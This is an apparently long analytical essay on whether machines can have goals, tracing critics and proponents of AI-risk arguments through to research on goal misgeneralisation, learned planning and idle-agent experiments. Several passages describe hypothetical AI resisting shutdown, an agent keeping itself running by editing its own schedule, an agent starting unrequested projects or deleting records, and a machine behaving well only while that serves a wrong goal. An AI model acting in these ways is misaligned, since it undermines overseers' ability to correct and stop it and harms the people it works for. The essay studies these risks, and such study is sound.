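The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, was more interested in how soon machines could have motives than in whether they could. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he told readers to relax, arguing that people who feared malevolent AI had confused real progress in one part of the field with the much harder job of building "sentient volitional intelligence".

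The progress Brooks had in mind was in machine learning. *Some AI items* (2014) quotes his examples of programs that "know" whether a picture shows a cat, or which part of a jet engine is about to fail. He considered this only a part of intelligence, and he didn't think faster computers would supply the rest. He compared the problem to flight, where people built winged aircraft for more than a century before anyone got one to land on a branch like a bird. That advance came mostly from a mathematical understanding of stalling. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years might produce AI with "the intentionality of a lizard", and that robots using it would be useful tools.

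Brooks supported his scepticism with Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's survey of 95 predictions about human-level AI, which found that experts had done no better than anyone else. Sotala replied in a comment that Brooks had said everyone was guessing, and then in the next paragraph had confidently said that human-level AI was too far off to worry about. The complaint is fair, because someone who doesn't know when human-level AI will arrive can't be confident that it is far off.

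Twelve years later, AI agents complete long tasks that are far beyond a lizard's abilities. Brooks might answer that his forecast was about intentionality, and that agents still have none. But then machines have gained the ability without the volition, and his reassurance depended on the two developing together. He had assumed that machines would become dangerous only once they could intend to harm us.

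Calling AI a tool also doesn't show that people can keep control of it. Harvey (2024) argues that people have mostly developed AI as tools with no motivations of their own, so any blame for robots taking over might belong entirely to their human users, because "the robots could not care less". He may well be right about the blame, but the risk of losing control of a machine doesn't depend on who is at fault.

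### Boden: nothing matters to a computer

Boden, who had spent her career using ideas from computing to study the mind, set out a different argument in a lecture at Cambridge in June 2018. She adapted it that year into an essay, *Robot Says: Whatever*, for the magazine *Aeon*. The essay begins with John Marcher, a character in a Henry James novella who discovers too late that nobody has ever really mattered to him. Boden says that this sets him apart from other people but not from AI systems, "for which nothing matters".

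She bases this claim on needs, whereas Searle had based it on consciousness. In 1943 the psychologist Abraham Maslow had sorted human needs into five levels, from biological needs such as food and sleep, through safety, love and belonging, and esteem, to self-fulfilment. According to Boden, people's goals matter to them because the goals grow out of needs like these. Rhys Taylor's *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018) quotes long passages of the essay to argue with it, including her example of a man queuing for a loaf of rye bread. He might be hungry, or he might want to impress a guest with cucumber sandwiches, test the bread for poison, paint it, or take it to a religious service. His goal is the same in each case, but it matters to him for a different reason.

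A computer has no such background, she says, because only living things have needs. The abstract of *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018* concludes that computers have "no real goals either". AlphaGo felt no satisfaction when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, whereas Kasparov was devastated when he lost to Deep Blue. In the essay, she writes that robots "certainly won't want to" take over society, a line quoted in The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025).

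Taylor objects that a machine might need things in order to last, whether or not it wants them. He also asks, if people are machines themselves, what mechanism is supposed to prevent AI from having desires. A reader of his post adds that no human chose to feel hunger, any more than a heat-seeking missile chose to seek heat.

Boden could answer the first point well. An animal that gets no food dies for good, while a computer that gets no electricity stops and then carries on as before when the power returns. It is hard to see what the computer has lost, which is a good reason to doubt that anything matters to today's machines.

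People use "need" in two ways. A plant needs water to live, and a carpenter needs a hammer to drive a nail. Boden means needs like the plant's, which an organism has whatever it is doing. The carpenter's need comes from the job and ends with it. Omohundro's chess robot needs electricity only in the carpenter's sense, and it would protect its power supply because it can't play chess without power.

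This is why her criticism of Omohundro fails. She says he begs the question by assuming that AI systems can care about their own preservation in the same sense that we do. His word "drives" does suggest this, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

Whether a machine cares matters more in the cases Boden discusses next, such as looking after lonely people in residential homes. She cites research in which one hour a week of personal attention, fitted to each resident's interests, greatly reduced their distress, and she thinks no computer could provide it. A machine's indifference might defeat the purpose of such care, but it doesn't protect people from a takeover. John Marcher is also an odd character to choose for reassurance, because the woman who spends her life at his side gains nothing from his failure to care about her.

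### Pinker, LeCun and Zador: no natural selection, no ambition

Pinker replied in 2014 on the website *Edge*, in a comment on *The Myth of AI*, a conversation with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He thought stories of AI disaster mistake one kind of male psychology for intelligence in general. Intelligence means finding new ways to reach a goal, he said, and "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He attributed despots and serial killers to natural selection in one species of primate. He found it telling that so few prophets imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to rule the world.

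LeCun and Zador developed the point in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* in 2019. Their argument can be put in four steps:

1. Intelligence supplies the means to a goal and never the goal itself.
2. In animals, natural selection supplied the goals, which are survival and reproduction. Among our primate ancestors, dominance helped with both.
3. AI systems have not been through natural selection.
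4. So they have no survival instinct and no urge to dominate.

LeCun and Zador support the second step with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and again the males compete. They conclude that the pursuit of dominance is linked to testosterone more than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

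They ask why a *sentient* AI would want to take over the world, and answer that it wouldn't. Unlike Searle's and Boden's arguments, theirs doesn't depend on machines feeling nothing, so the discovery that some AI system was conscious wouldn't refute it.

This reply works well against anyone who thinks a machine will become power-hungry simply by becoming clever. Bostrom didn't think so, and the critics' first step, separating intelligence from the desire for power, is close to his orthogonality thesis. But the critics conclude that a machine with no survival instinct won't try to survive, while Bostrom thought nearly any goal would give it a reason to.

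MIRI replied to Pinker that machines could do harm without hatred, and used invasive species as an illustration. A plant can take over an island without hating the native plants, because it is good at getting limited resources. The example illustrates that point well enough, but it is a poor answer to LeCun and Zador. Natural selection gave the plant its tendency to spread, and both men deny that machines have any such history.

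Stuart Russell's reply avoids this trouble because it uses no animals. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), also published on *Edge*, he wrote that the main concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", rather than machines mysteriously becoming conscious. A high-quality decision has high expected utility under a utility function that people have presumably written. Russell saw two problems. The function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down, and a capable enough system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task".

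He also explained why a small omission can have a large effect. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a driverless taxi might be able to take corners more or less roughly, on a scale from 0 to 10, and save one second with each step up. Passengers care about both arrival time and comfort, but the score includes only time. The taxi therefore corners at 10, without any hostility towards its passengers or any evolved drive to compete. It would do the same if each step saved only a thousandth of a second, because no loss of comfort lowers its score.

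Russell's first problem is less open to objection than his second. In the second, he says that *any* sufficiently capable system will prefer to go on existing, but like Omohundro he shows only that it would have a reason to. The second problem still casts doubt on the fourth step above, because it describes how a machine could seek survival without an instinct for it.

The third step is also open to question. AI systems don't evolve in the wild, but people keep the ones that work and discard the rest, as Butler's buyers did with watches. Whether this selection could produce anything like a drive depends on what people select for, and LeCun and Zador didn't discuss that question.

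Pinker later returned to the subject in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where he approved of Wiener's remark that a machine's danger to society comes "from what man makes of it". Wiener had meant this as a warning. LeCun and Zador end on a similar point, arguing that even in the worst case robots will stay under human command and "we will have only ourselves to blame".

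### Hill: where in the machine would a desire be?

Writing in Communications of the ACM, Hill asks people who believe in the Singularity to explain how wanting could arise in an actual computer. She thinks few of them try, and names Omohundro as a rare exception. Nobody concludes that a printer craves paper when it keeps producing blank pages. She sees no more reason to say that AlphaGo wanted to win, or that a neural network wants to learn what a zebra looks like, when the code only adds to and subtracts from numbers.

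To make the question exact she uses a Turing machine, Turing's mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of symbols, a set of internal states, and a table of rules. The rules say what the machine should do next, given its present state and the symbol it is reading. Most computer scientists accept that a Turing machine can compute anything that any computer can. Hill defines a volition, V, as whatever *yields* a goal, and then looks for somewhere to put it:

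- **On the tape.** Then V is just data, and she still has to ask how it got there.
- **Among the states or rules.** The same question comes up, because something must have caused the machine to include that state or rule.
- **In a random error.** A flipped bit could change what the machine does, but volition is deliberate and an accident isn't.
- **In the machine as a whole.** She rejects this because she thinks that people project emergent properties onto a machine from outside.
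- **In the running of the program.** A Turing machine is only a definition, so a process that is actually running isn't one.

She finds many ways to write a goal into the machine but no V that would produce one. She concludes that apparent will in a computer is a manifestation of a person's earlier will. Samuel had said nearly the same in 1960.

The same search also fails in a brain. A neuron fires when its inputs pass a threshold, and nobody would call that a volition. If V is in the wiring between neurons, genes and experience put it there, so one has to ask what came before it. Random firing isn't deliberate, and a pattern across the whole brain would be an emergent property. If the search shows that computers have no will, it also shows that people have none. Hill could answer that brains are not Turing machines, but she would then need to say what a brain has that makes the difference.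 She seems aware of this problem, and ends her article by admitting that none of her answers "quite captures the crux of the matter" and asking other computer scientists for a better one.

Her point about origins is stronger. If a person typed the goal in, it makes sense to say the will was that person's. This is less clear when a program revises its own goal, as a Turing machine can by writing on its tape. Imagine a thermostat program whose owner tells it to find the temperature at which her staff do the most work. After a month of trials it settles on 14 degrees, because shivering people type faster to keep warm. The owner's will came first and explains why the program has a target at all, but she never willed 14 degrees and might be appalled by it. Samuel's reply to Wiener had left the same gap between a goal's origin and its content.

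### What the critics deny, and what they allow

The critics who say that machines want nothing mean different things by "want". Most of them also accept, sometimes in passing, that machines could do harm without wanting anything.

| | What they deny | What they still consider possible |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Felt desire, and with it any real motive | Robots that kill everyone they recognise as human, because a conscious person programmed them to |
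| Boden | Felt desire | Machines that solve the problems we set them in ways that "don't suit us" |
| LeCun and Zador | An inborn urge to survive or dominate, and so the initiative to take over | AI weapons, failures in life-critical systems, and dangers nobody has foreseen |
| Hill | Initiative, in the sense of a goal that begins with the machine | "Plenty of risk" from goals that people programmed |

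In *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence*, an interview for the *British Academy Review*, Boden (2018) gives two reasons why robots won't take over. They won't be intelligent enough, and they won't want to, because they do what people designed them to do. She then concedes, "but, of course", that they might solve a problem in ways we don't like. Wiener and Russell feared the same thing, Wiener in the case of the bottle factory and Russell in the case of variables missing from a score. Boden evidently thought it a minor difficulty, which it is for a machine of limited ability.

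None of these critics denies that a machine can steer towards an outcome and find ways round obstacles. Searle comes closest, since he says that computers have literally "no autonomy, and no agency", but he accepts that a computer can win at chess. According to *Machine Intentions*, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker had already argued in 1981 that machines cannot act at all, because actions require intentions. Deep Blue beat Kasparov whether or not what it did counts as "playing" or "acting", and the fear of machine takeover depends only on behaviour of this kind.

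### What would keep an indifferent machine working?

The critics have a better argument than the one about malice. People who finish a job go on to something else because they get hungry or bored or have ambitions. If nothing matters to a machine, it's not clear why it would start another project, or pursue the old one further than anyone wanted.

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) gives the example of Watson, the IBM computer that beat the best human players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Afterwards, its opponents made plans to do other things, and somebody switched Watson off. It could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city, but it could not plan a trip there. Agar says that agency comes in degrees, and that Watson had very little. People supply the agency when they use a spreadsheet or a hammer, and they had done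 the same with computers.

Agar also accuses Bostrom of confusing two claims. The first is that if a superintelligence forms the goal of wiping out humanity, people will probably be unable to stop it. The second is that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence that forms this goal. Agar thinks Bostrom's thought experiments support only the first claim, and that only the second would justify delaying AI research.

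Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) goes further and says that Omohundro's chess program could not behave as he describes. A chess program searches for good moves within a space of possible moves, and its goal has meaning only within that space. No amount of computing power would let it discover that it ought to disable its off switch, because that isn't a chess move. According to the post, it would beg the question to reply that engineers could widen the space to include the outside world.

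That last answer is right about chess programs, but it no longer works because customers now pay for AI agents that act on real computers. An agent that repairs websites has to search among such actions to do its job, so nobody has to assume a wider space of actions for the sake of argument.

One simple answer to the broader question of what would keep a machine going if it doesn't care is that people can give it an open-ended goal, so it doesn't have to form one itself. "Make as many bottles as possible" can never be finished, and neither can "increase the company's profits", which a business might really ask for. Even a goal that sounds limited can be open-ended, as with Bostrom's hypothetical machine that makes exactly 32 paperclips and then checks them forever.

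A machine also doesn't need a reason to continue. A program runs until its stopping condition is met, and if it has no such condition, or never meets it, it keeps running. People stop for reasons that nobody has to write down, such as getting tired, feeling sorry for someone, or starting to wonder whether the task is worth it. These are all ways of caring about something. If Boden is right that nothing matters to a computer, it lacks our reasons for stopping as well as for starting.

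People could write better stopping rules, but Hibbard, much like Vinge, expected competition to make them careless about the dangers of such machines.

This answer applies mainly to machines with open-ended instructions, and many tasks do end. If an agent repairs the booking website, reports that it has finished and halts, the critics can reasonably ask what would make it start anything else. It has no boredom or ambition, and it has finished its instructions. Anyone who still expects trouble from this agent has to explain where an additional goal would come from.

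Agar expected this kind of trouble to be manageable because he thought machines would acquire agency in small steps, which would give people ample protection. Agents have improved step by step since then. But small steps are less useful if, as Bostrom worried, a machine with the wrong goal behaves well for as long as good behaviour serves it. This worry again depends on the machine having a wrong goal, and Agar had asked for evidence that it would.

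Most of the replies therefore do not refute his distinction between the two statements. Russell, Hibbard and MIRI showed that a machine without feelings could pursue a harmful goal and keep pursuing it. They did not show how likely a machine is to develop such a goal when nobody gave it one. That depends on how AI systems acquire their goals, and in 2014 both sides were still arguing mainly about hypothetical machines.

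## How training and use could give a machine goals, 2012 to 2025

Where an AI system's goals come from may not matter much if the system only answers questions. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building such systems in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critical review of the organisation that later became MIRI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic and shows the driver the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and the program has no goal that tricking the driver into taking its advice would serve.

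Karnofsky called this kind of program a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both calculate which action would maximize some measure, but a tool shows a person the calculation, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculating from acting in nearly all software, so they could build extremely intelligent machines that calculate but don't act.

### Would a tool stay a tool?

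Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, where he renamed Karnofsky's tools "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". The new name draws attention to the plans. People can check driving directions at a glance. But a commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed out that most of the benefit of a very intelligent machine would come from big, complicated plans that people follow without really understanding them. If the measure used to choose a plan leaves something out, as the score of Russell's taxi left out the passengers' comfort, the people following the plan will do the damage themselves.

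*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool could recommend putting itself in charge without any ambition, just by answering a question correctly. Suppose someone asks it for the best plan that uses only the resources they control. The tool is one of those resources and may be smarter than anyone on the staff, so the best plan could well be to let it run things, though the person can still say no.

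A system administrator in the same discussion described a more ordinary way for a tool to become an agent. The administrator would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. The results sometimes surprised the administrator, even after long experience.

In 2016 the writer Gwern made a general argument from this habit in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. People who have to approve every decision are a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described, so a trading firm that removes them can trade much faster than one that keeps them. Something similar happened in chess. In the human-computer teams that Vinge had hoped for, the humans at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of the humans' mistakes, some of which were just misclicks.

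Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own data and experiments learns more from them. He offered a short proof that an agent can't be worse than a tool, since it can always choose to do nothing except talk. The proof shows that extra options can't make a perfect agent worse, but not that developers can train an equally good agent for the same money. Gwern himself called reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", and language models learned most of what they know by predicting fixed collections of text, without taking any actions. The economic argument has held up better. Developers turned these predictors into agents because customers would rather have a website repaired than get advice on how to repair it.

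In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepted that people would build agents but denied that useful agents need broad goals. He argued that people value AI for services, such as translating a book or designing a spacecraft, and that these practical tasks are limited in scope and duration. People worried about superintelligence had used the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, but Drexler pointed out that it also allows a superintelligent system to have the goal of translating one sentence. Such a system would gain nothing from seizing more computers, he argued, and training could remove any tendency to waste effort that way. Drexler thought even AI research could be divided into limited tasks, so an intelligence explosion would not need an agent that improves itself.

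This is a good answer to Omohundro's robot, whose goal is to win chess games forever. It is only a partial answer to the coffee robot, because even a robot with a limited task has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes. Limits still help, since a robot with ten minutes to fetch coffee would gain nothing from a plan to seize power that takes a year. Drexler also admitted that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he worried that people would build agents to pursue open-ended goals such as making money.

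Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence: LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler thought his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He had expected systems made of many specialised parts. Instead, one language model may translate a letter, write code and run a shop's accounts, so what it learns in training for one task can affect how it does the others.

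### What one step of training does

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They give a large network a passage, and it assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. They then adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word more probable. After training on enough text, the network can continue a recipe or a legal contract, but it is still a poor assistant. It might respond to a question with three more questions, as if continuing a list.

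*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) lists the stages that typically follow. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, first with rewards based on people's judgements and then with rewards for results that a program can check. Developers intend some of these stages specifically to shape the model's values.

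One step of reinforcement learning is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a model can give only two answers to a question, A and B. Each has a score, and the probability of A depends on the gap between the scores:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Both scores start at 0, so each answer has a probability of 0.50. The model happens to give answer A, and a checking program awards it a reward of 1. A standard rule then changes each score:

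change = step size × reward × (G − P)

Here P is the answer's probability, and G is 1 for the answer the model gave and 0 for the other. With a step size of 1, the calculation is:

- Score of A: 0 + 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5
- Score of B: 0 + 1 × 1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.5
- New P(A): 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73

If the model gives A again and receives another reward, the probability of A rises to 0.82, then to 0.87 after a third reward. If it gives B and receives no reward, the scores don't change.

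The reward is a number that the training program uses in a multiplication, and the model may never represent it. This calculation involves no desire, so it is misleading to picture the model as craving reward the way a dog craves biscuits. Drexler makes the same point when he says that rewards direct the training process but are not sources of value for agents.

Many such steps can still produce behaviour that steers towards an outcome. In a real model, the same parameters affect the scores of many answers, so a step that makes one answer more likely also changes what the model does in similar situations. Suppose developers train an agent to repair websites and reward it whenever the site ends up working. Attempts that stop at the first error message get no reward, while attempts that look for the fault elsewhere sometimes succeed. No fixed list of commands will repair thousands of sites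 with different faults. Training therefore favours processes inside the network that find faults and get round obstacles, even though the developers never wrote a rule about persistence.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found this kind of steering inside a small network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, and nobody programmed it to plan.

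The researchers found the network's plans in particular parts of its memory, where high values mark the direction a box will later move. The network extends a path forwards from each box and backwards from each target. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so that another route can replace them. When the researchers wiped the parts of the memory that hold these plans, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they wiped the other parts. They could also change the network's next move by rewriting a stored plan.

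The network has a goal in the behavioural sense, and we know roughly how it works, but it represents nothing except boxes and walls.

### Learning the wrong goal

The Sokoban network learned the goal its trainers intended. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked what happens when a network learns to search for good plans but judges them by a different standard from the one used in training. They called a learned system that does its own searching a "mesa-optimiser", and the problem of matching its goal to the training goal "inner alignment". They admitted that the work was still speculative, and noted that a learned system that doesn't search for the best option might not pursue a wrong goal to such harmful extremes.

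The two goals can differ, just as a program trained in mazes with green exit doors may learn to go to green things rather than to exits. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that this can happen in next-word prediction as well as in reinforcement learning. It compares this to human evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sweet food that helped them find scarce nourishment but now makes people fat.

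The standard experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from ordinary failures in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

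The raw scores can make this failure look like a partial success. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues did find signs that their agent was not completely indifferent to the coin, since it missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it would have.

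CoinRun shows that an agent can remain skilled without pursuing the goal its trainers intended. It doesn't show that the agent had a rich inner goal, or even which goal it had, because "go right" and "reach the end of the level" also coincide in these levels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity". The paper also discusses Richens and Everitt's result that an agent must have learned how its environment works if it remains capable when that environment changes. But the result takes the agent's goal as given, so it doesn't guarantee that an agent with an accurate picture of the world has the right goal.

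Language models can make the same kind of mistake. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a test in which Gopher, an early language model from DeepMind, had to evaluate expressions. It had learned to ask for the values of unknown variables, but it asked a question even when no variables were unknown. It had apparently learned to ask before answering, rather than to ask only when something was missing.

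The problem was easy to fix in CoinRun. When Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), they scattered the coins over the last fifth of each level during training, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. But they already knew that the agent could confuse moving right with getting the coin. Someone who didn't suspect this would have no reason to move the coins.

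*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a method that looks for such cases automatically. Suppose the coin is at the end of 99 training levels and in the middle of one. An agent that always runs to the end succeeds 99% of the time, so training for the highest average score does little to change this behaviour. Regret is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. On the unusual level the regret is 1, the maximum, so a method that tries to reduce the worst regret concentrates on that level. The researchers proved that an agent that comes close enough to minimising its worst expected regret avoids this kind of misgeneralisation, while one trained for a high average may not. In their grid-world experiments, the regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal behaviour. The method can't help if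 none of the levels it can generate separates the two goals.

Brown and Young made the most systematic study of what agents learn to pursue. They trained agents in mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, then trained some of them again with a different object. Afterwards they tested the agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, putting two objects in each maze and recording which the agent reached first. Often the agent had never had to choose between those two objects before.

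Nothing in the training determined how the agents should choose, but their choices were consistent enough for Brown and Young to give each object a single score for each agent and predict which of two objects it would choose more often. The predictions were correct for about 90% of the pairs they had held back. They used the same formula as in the worked example, so a score gap of 1 means that the agent chooses the preferred object 73% of the time. The agents' choices generally depended more on shape than colour. The agents also kept preferences from the first stage after the second, even for features that the second-stage object lacked. If the objects from the two stages shared a feature, the agents preferred that feature more strongly and were slower to develop preferences for new ones.

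The study supports two claims that earlier writers had mostly assumed. Agents can carry consistent preferences into situations their training never covered, and later training doesn't necessarily erase what they learned first. These agents are tiny and their preference for crosses is harmless, but the findings are relevant to language models because developers train those models in several stages and often expect the last stages to correct the earlier ones.

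### Selection by competition, or by breeders

Developers' choices about which systems to keep are also a slower kind of training. LeCun and Zador had argued that machines lack an urge to dominate because they never went through natural selection. But in 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition among developers already acts as natural selection on AI systems and will favour self-interested ones.

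The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered in 2024 that the selection of AI systems looks more like the domestication of animals. In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry writes that people decide which systems get to "reproduce", and they choose cooperative, friendly and obedient ones. He would expect AI systems to develop a drive for self-preservation only if they escaped human control and copied themselves, as domestic animals can go feral. He thinks people should probably ban AI that replicates itself.

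Domestication better describes how companies now develop AI. But breeders get the traits they select for, which may not be the traits they want. Boudry mentions that ChatGPT is obedient to the point of obsequiousness. Presumably few people wanted a flatterer, but when they judged answers one at a time, they preferred the pleasant ones, and this selected for flattery too.

The same could happen with caution. Suppose two versions of an agent start out equally popular, and each one's use grows every month in proportion to the jobs it finishes. One asks permission before anything risky and finishes 8 jobs a day, while the other doesn't ask and finishes 10. The second version's use relative to the first's grows by a factor of 10/8 = 1.25 each month, so after ten months it has about nine-tenths of the market, even though no customer wanted an agent that doesn't ask. If it then deletes a few companies'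 records, customers may go back to the cautious one, and selection will work as Boudry expects. Whether this happens depends on whether the harm is visible and whether the people choosing the agent are the ones who suffer it.

The bolder agent in this example spreads because it finishes more jobs, and it needn't do anything to protect itself, so the example doesn't show that selection makes machines self-interested. Hendrycks's conclusion also requires that systems that protect themselves or seek influence do better than those that don't. That could happen if a system makes itself hard for customers to replace, much as Butler expected, but this is a prediction about the market and doesn't follow from competition alone.

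Boudry proposes giving every system conditional goals, which apply only while it is running and always give way to new instructions. He would also set its reward to zero whenever it resists being shut down. The proposal is sensible, but the penalty works only when the trainers notice the resistance. As with the CoinRun agent, they would also have to find out whether the system learned the condition they meant or one that only matched it in training.

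### Initiative from a loop and a timer

The critics had asked what would make an agent start on anything else once it had finished its job. A language model on its own does nothing between messages, and indeed halts after each reply. Developers turn it into an agent with an ordinary program that works in a loop:

1. The program sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model replies with a command, such as one to open an error log.
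3. The program runs the command and adds the result to the record.
4. It goes back to the first step, unless the model has replied that the job is finished.

The agent persists partly because the model generates another approach to try and partly because the loop keeps prompting it. Developers can add memory by having the program save notes to a file and include them in later messages. The agent can then resume a project days later, even though the model's parameters haven't changed.

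A timer can give an agent initiative in the everyday sense. Suppose the owner of the booking website sets the program to wake the agent at seven every morning with the instruction "Check the inbox and deal with whatever needs doing." On Tuesday the agent finds a complaint that the site is slow and starts rewriting the database. The owner didn't ask for a new database, but one line in the schedule did ask the agent to find work for itself. System administrators have long used the name "daemons" for programs that run in the background like this without waiting for a person.

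The model, not the owner, chose the project, so any odd preference left over from training now affects which projects get started as well as how the agent carries them out. Hill would say that the will here is the owner's, and she would be right about the timer but not about the choice of project.

A major safety advantage of built-in initiative is that people can remove it. If an owner deletes the timer, the agent waits. This stops being true if the agent has permission to edit its own schedule, which owners may find convenient because the agent can then remind itself to check on yesterday's repair. Such an agent can keep itself running without any desire to go on existing if it decides that the job isn't quite finished.

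### "Computers Don't Want"

In 2025 Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which brought these arguments to a general audience. They argue that a machine trained to succeed behaves as though it wants to succeed, whether or not it feels anything. In the book's online supplement, *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, they say that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective, and that engineers can't get docile tools just by wanting them. They add that companies are deliberately building agents because their users want them, the same economic argument Gwern made.

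The computer scientist Lance Fortnow replied that October in a blog post, *Computers Don't Want* (2025). A computer, he says, is a Turing machine that follows simple instructions and has no desires. Simple instructions can produce behaviour too complex for anyone to understand, and Rice's theorem rules out any general method for working out from a program's code what its output will be like. But he thinks our failure to understand a program isn't evidence that it has desires. If an AI seems to pursue goals, he writes, "it's a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency". He is more worried about people who misuse AI or trust it too much.

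Yudkowsky and Soares are right about behaviour within a task. Rewarding success favours persistence, as in the website example, and the Sokoban network shows that training can produce real planning that nobody programmed. But a "driven" agent may be one that tries longer, one that tries more unusual methods, or one that refuses to stop when the job is done. Training for success directly rewards the first two, but whether it rewards the third depends on the scoring. In Brown and Young's mazes, the agent lost a tenth of a point for each step and the episode ended when it reached the object, so it scored higher by finishing quickly. According to Fortnow, the book moves from the claim that we can reason about AI as though it had desires to treating superintelligence as something that acts in its own interest. An agent that tries very hard to repair a website may have no interests beyond the website,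 and showing that it has them would take a separate argument.

Fortnow's reply has the same weakness as Samuel's and Hill's, since people's goals also have outside causes and are still goals. Several of his readers raised similar objections and asked what brains do that is so different from computation.

He also complains that treating computers as agents "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". Sometimes it does, as when someone says a printer "craves" paper. But Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works for every program, and researchers can still understand a particular one. Taufeeque and colleagues did this for the Sokoban network and found that its mechanism was a planner. Saying that the network pushes boxes in order to get them onto targets is a fair summary of that mechanism.

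Fortnow's view offers some hope, because it implies that people who control the training can change the behaviour. Researchers did so in CoinRun by scattering the coins. The maze agents are less encouraging, because they kept some of their old preferences after taking on a new goal in the second stage of training. Similarly, a system trained to drop a bad habit may learn the new behaviour without entirely losing the old one.

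## Experiments on what language models do unasked, 2024 to 2026

An odd preference left over from training should be easiest to see in an agent with nothing to do. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave language models a memory and a way to message a human operator, but no task. He ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each. In each run, a program called the model ten times and passed it its notes from the previous call, as in the usual agent loop.

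In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set itself a project. One chose ant colonies, invented an algorithm in which ants leave repellent trails as well as attractive ones, and wrote a program for it that it could not run. Four other agents experimented on themselves, including one that wrongly predicted its first action in the next cycle. The remaining seven philosophised about their own nature. Agents set themselves projects in all six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, and philosophised in all three with Claude Opus 4.1. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended.

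These results are weaker evidence about initiative than they seem. The prompt allowed the models to do what they wanted, but it also described them as designed for "continuous exploration" and required them to choose what to explore. An agent that picks ant colonies is choosing only the subject and is otherwise following that instruction, much like the booking-site agent that starts at seven and looks for work. No agent tried to gain power, but that is also weak evidence, because the agents could only write notes and messages.

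Szeider also asked the models to rate the runs for signs of experience, on a scale from 1 (none) to 10 (as much as a person). GPT-5 gave its own runs a 1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own an average of 8.3. The same run could score anywhere from 1 to 9 depending on the model rating it. This is the only result here that concerns felt desire, and it mostly shows that a model's ratings are very weak evidence of it.

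In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island. Each agent spent thirty hours alone with some hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents climbed, built towers, bowled with the rock and laid out constellations on the ground. One discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produced extra cubes, which gave it an unlimited supply, and it used 31 cubes to spell its name. After accidentally throwing the ring into the sea, it built a heart as a memorial.

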